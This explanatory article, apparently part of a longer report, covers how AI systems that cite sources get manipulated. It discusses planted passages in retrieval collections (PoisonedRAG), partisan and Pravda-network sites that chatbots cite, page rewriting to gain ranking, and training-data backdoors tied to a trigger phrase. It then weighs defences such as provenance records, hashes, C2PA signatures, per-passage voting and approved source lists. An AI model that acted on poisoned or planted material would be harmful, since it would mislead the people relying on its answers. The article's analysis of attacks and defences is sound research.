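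A court could reduce this risk by having both sides agree on a method before anyone sees the results. If the system retrieves its sources, the court could also order the company to remove the disputed pages and report how often the claim still appears.

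## Can someone manipulate an AI that tracks its sources?

Some people want AI systems to make false claims, and a system that relies on documents gives them several ways to try. They can target the documents it retrieves, the signals it uses to rank them, or the documents in its training data. Researchers call planting documents for this purpose data poisoning.

| Target | When the change takes effect | What a reader can see |
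|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | When the system next fetches or indexes the page | The planted page, if the answer cites it |
| Ranking signals | When the search program next ranks its results | The cited page, but not why it outranked others |
| Training documents | When the developer trains a new model | Nothing |

### Planted texts in a search collection

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested the first kind of attack in *PoisonedRAG*. For each question, they chose a wrong answer and added five texts to collections of millions. The models then gave the chosen wrong answer about 90% of the time. To work, a planted text has to rank among the top search results for the question and then lead the model to the wrong answer.

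Five planted texts make up about 0.0002% of a collection of 2.7 million passages, but that share hardly matters because the search program discards everything except the top few results. In the main tests the model read only five passages, so the planted texts could fill its whole input. The attacker also needs to know roughly what people will ask and be able to add texts to the collection. Adding texts is easy on the open web and much harder in a hospital's internal library.

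Better citations would not have shown that these answers were wrong. The planted text supports the wrong answer and the model relied on it, so a citation to that text would be both correct and faithful.

### Partisan sites in election answers

Someone who wants to plant a claim on the open web can publish a website. In September 2026, analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested whether chatbots cite partisan sites that look like local newspapers. They asked seven chatbots election questions involving six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites of this kind. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. Another 7.7% figure covers answers whose wording mentioned no source except a partisan site.

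The rates ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. If each chatbot got the same 24 questions, one answer changes a chatbot's rate by about four percentage points, so small differences between chatbots mean little.

A site's name often doesn't show who owns it. American Independent Media runs The Alaska Independent. One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans, is behind The Alaska Navigator. The Juneau Independent, an unrelated local news outlet with a similar name, identified both owners.

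The audit's questions involved sites that NewsGuard had already selected, so the results do not show that half of all election answers rest on partisan sites. The audit also counted citations rather than false statements, and a partisan site can publish accurate articles. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells ratings that would warn readers about such sites. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, but this difference may only reflect how much more the progressive networks published during the period.

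One person can influence which sources chatbots cite. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) describes the Ballot Brief, an election site that one man built with AI to influence chatbots. When The Washington Post tested chatbots with election questions, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude first relied on voter guides from established non-profits, but frequently linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests.

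### How much the Pravda network matters

The best-known suspected attempt to influence chatbots is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Russian websites. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*, the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. It copies them from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, had concluded that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than human readers. The group called the tactic "LLM grooming".

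In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. That October, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the explanation for this. For *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025), they tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern with 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. They found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites (UTS, 2025).

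The two studies used different prompts and different sets of chatbots, so the lower figure does not refute the higher one. They measured both how often chatbots repeated false claims and how often they linked to the Pravda network. A chatbot can repeat a false claim without having got it from the network, because the network copies claims that Russian state media also publish. In NewsGuard's audit, 56 of 450 answers, or 12%, linked to the network's articles, which is much closer to the 8% in the later study. Neither study establishes that the articles changed what models learn in training, since a chatbot with web search could have found them when it answered.

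Alyukov and colleagues attribute the references to data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little. If only propaganda sites have covered a story, a search returns their articles. In *AI and Data Voids*, Sadeghi (2025) also describes propaganda as exploiting such gaps, although she works for NewsGuard and warns of deliberate seeding. The two explanations can both be true, because planted articles are most likely to be found where they have no competition. But they suggest different remedies. If voids are the main problem, publishing accurate articles may help more than hunting for planted ones.

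A later test, from July 2026, partly supports this view. NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran, and put them to six chatbots with web access. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. They left false stories unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries on search pages did worse than both. NPR also cites a working paper by the political scientist Morgan Wack, which found that AI tools give more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

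Planted sources still seem to do some harm. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded, though hard questions could explain both the failures and the citations. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports another study, in which four chatbots cited state-controlled media in 35% of their answers about foreign policy. Citing state media can be reasonable, for instance to report a government's position.

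NewsGuard (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported just over 28% for January 2026. The company attributes the rise partly to live web search, which gave chatbots access to unreliable sites. Chatbots also became more willing to answer, and each audit uses current false claims, so some audits may have been harder than others.

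### What gets a page to the top

An attacker can also change how a page ranks without changing its facts. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024) showed in *GEO* that rewriting a page could raise its visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. The most effective changes, such as adding quotations and statistics, made the page look better supported.

In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) got a different result when they gave models web pages that took opposite sides of disputed questions. The models mostly favoured pages that closely matched the question, and largely ignored whether a page had scientific references or a neutral tone. Both results can hold, because the first study measured how prominently an answer used a page, while the second measured which side the model took. In both studies, the models responded to features that the page's writer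 controls, whether or not the page is true.

Manipulation is a problem for any system that rewards visible sourcing. Someone planting false claims can add references without having evidence, because the ranking program counts them. Signals that other people control, such as links from established sites, are harder to fake, but groups of sites can link to each other and copied content can inflate a trust score.

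### Two hundred and fifty documents

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, the largest study of poisoned pretraining data at the time. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and a run of random tokens. They wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the phrase.

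The attack worked at every model size tested with 250 such documents, but not reliably with 100. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, had trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of them. If an attacker needed a fixed share of the data, as researchers had often assumed, an attack that took 250 documents for the smallest model would have taken more than 5,000 for the largest.

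Gibberish is easy to notice and is not a false claim. Also, no other document taught the model what should follow the trigger phrase, whereas someone who plants documents to make a model give the wrong year for the Space Needle has to outweigh all the pages that give the right one. The finding therefore applies more to subjects that few documents cover than to well-known facts. The experiment also did not include models as large as today's leading ones.

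Other experiments did plant false or slanted claims. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced 0.001% of a model's training tokens with misinformation about vaccines. The model then produced 4.8% more harmful medical content, but poisoned models did as well as clean ones on standard medical benchmarks. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), another team poisoned 0.1% of the training data to try to make models favour a particular product or factual claim without any trigger. The effect lasted through the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. That 0.1% is about 600 times the share that the 250 documents made up in the largest model's data.

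### Whether provenance records would have caught them

A record of where each training document came from would have listed the 250 documents but would not have marked them as planted. A filter for random text could have removed them before training, but it would not have caught Alber and colleagues' vaccine articles, which were fluent prose.

Records are more useful once someone has seen the fault. A developer who knows the trigger phrase can search the training data for it, as OLMoTrace does for the words of an answer, and find all 250 documents in seconds. The records give the documents' web addresses, so the developer can remove everything else from the same sites. But developers may never see the fault if they don't know the phrase, because the model behaves normally when the phrase is absent.

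Influence scores may not help much, because each of the 250 documents can score close to zero, like pages that repeat the same fact. In Clarke and colleagues' experiments, poisoned data that had little effect alone became effective when mixed with clean data, so inspecting each source separately could miss the problem.

Custody records can stop one kind of tampering. Many training datasets are lists of web addresses, and someone may change a page after the list is published but before a developer downloads it. Carlini and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of captioned images. If the list includes a hash of each item, a short code computed from its contents, the developer can detect any later change. But the check also rejects harmless changes, such as a resized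 image, and accepts anything that was already poisoned when the list was published.

### Ratings next to the sources

Since May 2026, NewsGuard's browser extension has shown a score next to each source that ChatGPT and Gemini cite. The Russian state news agency TASS, for example, scores 15 out of 100, and the extension advises "maximum caution", according to NewsGuard (2026).

A score rates a publisher's general record, so it does not establish whether a particular article is true or supports the claim. A site also has no score until someone rates it. The Alaska Independent registered its website on 30 May 2026, less than four months before the audit appeared. Someone planting claims can register a new site whenever the old one gets a bad score.

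Few people see the ratings. The NewsGuard extension costs $4.95 a month, and Chrome's store lists 20,000 users. There is also little evidence that ratings change what people believe. In a 2020 field study described by Nieman Lab, Aslett and colleagues studied more than 3,300 volunteers, about 970 of whom let researchers monitor their online reading. The extension did not measurably improve the average participant's news diet or correct false beliefs, though people who had read the most unreliable news did shift somewhat towards better sources. The study predates chatbots. A score beside a chatbot's citation might have more effect, or it might have less because so few readers look at citations.

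A chatbot's developer could use the same ratings to rank sources before the model reads them. That would protect every user, but it would also give the rating company influence over what they all read.

### Signed records of custody

C2PA, the coalition that works on chain of custody, publishes a standard for signing digital files. It works in four steps:

1. A camera or program writes a list of statements about a file, such as when someone made it, what edits followed and whether AI generated it.
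2. It computes a hash of the file and adds this to the list.
3. It signs the list with a secret key. A certificate identifies who holds the key.
4. Anyone who receives the file can recompute the hash and check the signature. If the file or the list has changed, the check fails.

A valid signature shows that the holder of the key signed this exact file and these statements, but not that the statements or the file's contents are true. The owners of The Alaska Independent could validly sign every article. Their signatures might still help if the certificate named the company behind the site rather than just the site.

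Signatures are most useful against impersonation. In NPR's test, Meta AI credited the French magazine *Le Point* with a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. The magazine never ran the story, but pro-Russian sites had spread a video that imitated its branding. If *Le Point* signed all its videos, a system could notice that this one lacked a signature. But a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery, because most genuine videos lack one too and many platforms remove signatures from uploaded files.

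Even a valid signature can mislead if the device that made it has a flaw. In September 2025 a photographer got a Nikon camera to sign an image it hadn't taken, and Nikon suspended its signing service and revoked the certificates.

A signature covers a whole file, but a chatbot's retrieval system cuts documents into passages. The system would have to check the signature before cutting the document and store the result with every passage, or the signature would be lost before the text reaches the model.

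### Reading each passage separately

When a model reads all its passages together, one planted passage can affect how it treats the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) propose a way to prevent this in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*. The model answers the question once for each passage, without seeing the others, and a program combines the answers, in the simplest version by taking a vote.

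Suppose a system retrieves ten passages about the year the Space Needle opened. Seven lead to the answer 1962, one leads to 1964, and two contain no answer. If a planter replaces *m* of the passages, the worst case is that all *m* had supported 1962 and now support 1964. The right answer still wins if:

7 − *m* > 1 + *m*

This guarantee holds for one or two planted passages, but three would produce a tie. The guarantee doesn't depend on how cleverly the planter writes, because each passage gets one vote whatever it contains.

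The method limits the influence of a few pages, but the majority can still be wrong. The vote could fail if five of the ten passages were planted, as in an attack like PoisonedRAG. A network of 150 sites that carry the same articles could also supply most of the passages, and in a data void there may be no accurate ones to outvote them. A program could allow one vote per publisher, but it would first have to identify which sites share an owner.

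Reading the pages separately also takes ten runs of the model instead of one, and it can miss answers that depend on combining pages. For example, if one page names a company's owner and another gives that person's home town, the model needs both pages to work out the home town of the company's owner.

### Approved collections

A developer can instead restrict the system to approved sources. In June 2026, NewsGuard launched a chatbot that draws only on about 12,000 publishers that its staff rate as reliable. According to NewsGuard (2026), the chatbot also checks its answers against a catalogue of 64,000 false claims. The announcement refers to a sample comparison with other chatbots but gives no error rate.

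Requiring publishers to be approved would keep out the Ballot Brief and the Pravda network, as long as nobody approved them. If no approved publisher has covered a false story, the system finds nothing to cite and can decline to answer, which is safer than repeating the story. But some approved publishers let outsiders write for them. Approval also filters only what the system retrieves, so a claim the underlying model learned from poisoned training data could still appear.

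Limiting an AI to an approved list of sources reduces what it can find. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that the only article debunking one conspiracy theory was in Turkish, and that a chatbot with open search found and summarised it. An approved list compiled mostly outside Turkey might have left that article out.

### Exposure and credibility

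Visible sources help auditors catch people who plant misleading material. NewsGuard could count partisan sites, and The Washington Post could identify the Ballot Brief, only because the chatbots displayed what they cited. Outsiders can't check the training data of most commercial models in the same way. One auditor can also protect many readers. After NPR gave Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing no longer showed summaries for them.

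Citations also help whoever plants false information, because a link from a chatbot can make an unknown site look as if somebody has checked it. Citations slightly raise trust even though readers seldom open them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* gives an example from the November 2026 midterm elections. On 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas, a fake video appeared that accused the Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated its falsehoods. Jessica Brandt, who wrote the article, argues that this repetition gives an influence campaign more credibility than a social media post can.

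Hiding the sources would not solve the problem, because the system would still read the planted pages and nobody could discover them. How much showing them helps depends on how quickly someone checks them. An audit that appears months after a site starts can protect later readers, but a false story released during early voting only has to mislead people for two weeks.

### Sources written by AI

Planting pages used to require people to write them. The Ballot Brief shows that one man with AI can now produce a site that chatbots cite widely, and NPR reports that at least one pro-Kremlin site has used AI to publish more. *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans* (2025), by the marketing firm Graphite, classified about half of new English-language web articles as AI-written. AI-written articles made up about 14% of the articles in Google's results. Both figures rely on a detection program,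 which makes mistakes.

Research papers are affected too. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap response to AI and describes a growing number of "thin papers of narrow scope". Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. They rose again in October, to 42,152, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026). A limit per person can't reduce the total if enough new people submit. These counts don't measure how many papers AI wrote, or how many of those are wrong.

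An AI-written page can be accurate, since a careful author may use AI to write up good evidence. But many AI-written pages can repeat one model's mistake in different words. A program that looks for copied text would count these pages as independent, and a vote among separately read passages would count each one. If a chatbot then cites them for the same mistake, the claim appears to have many sources when its only source is the model that made it up.
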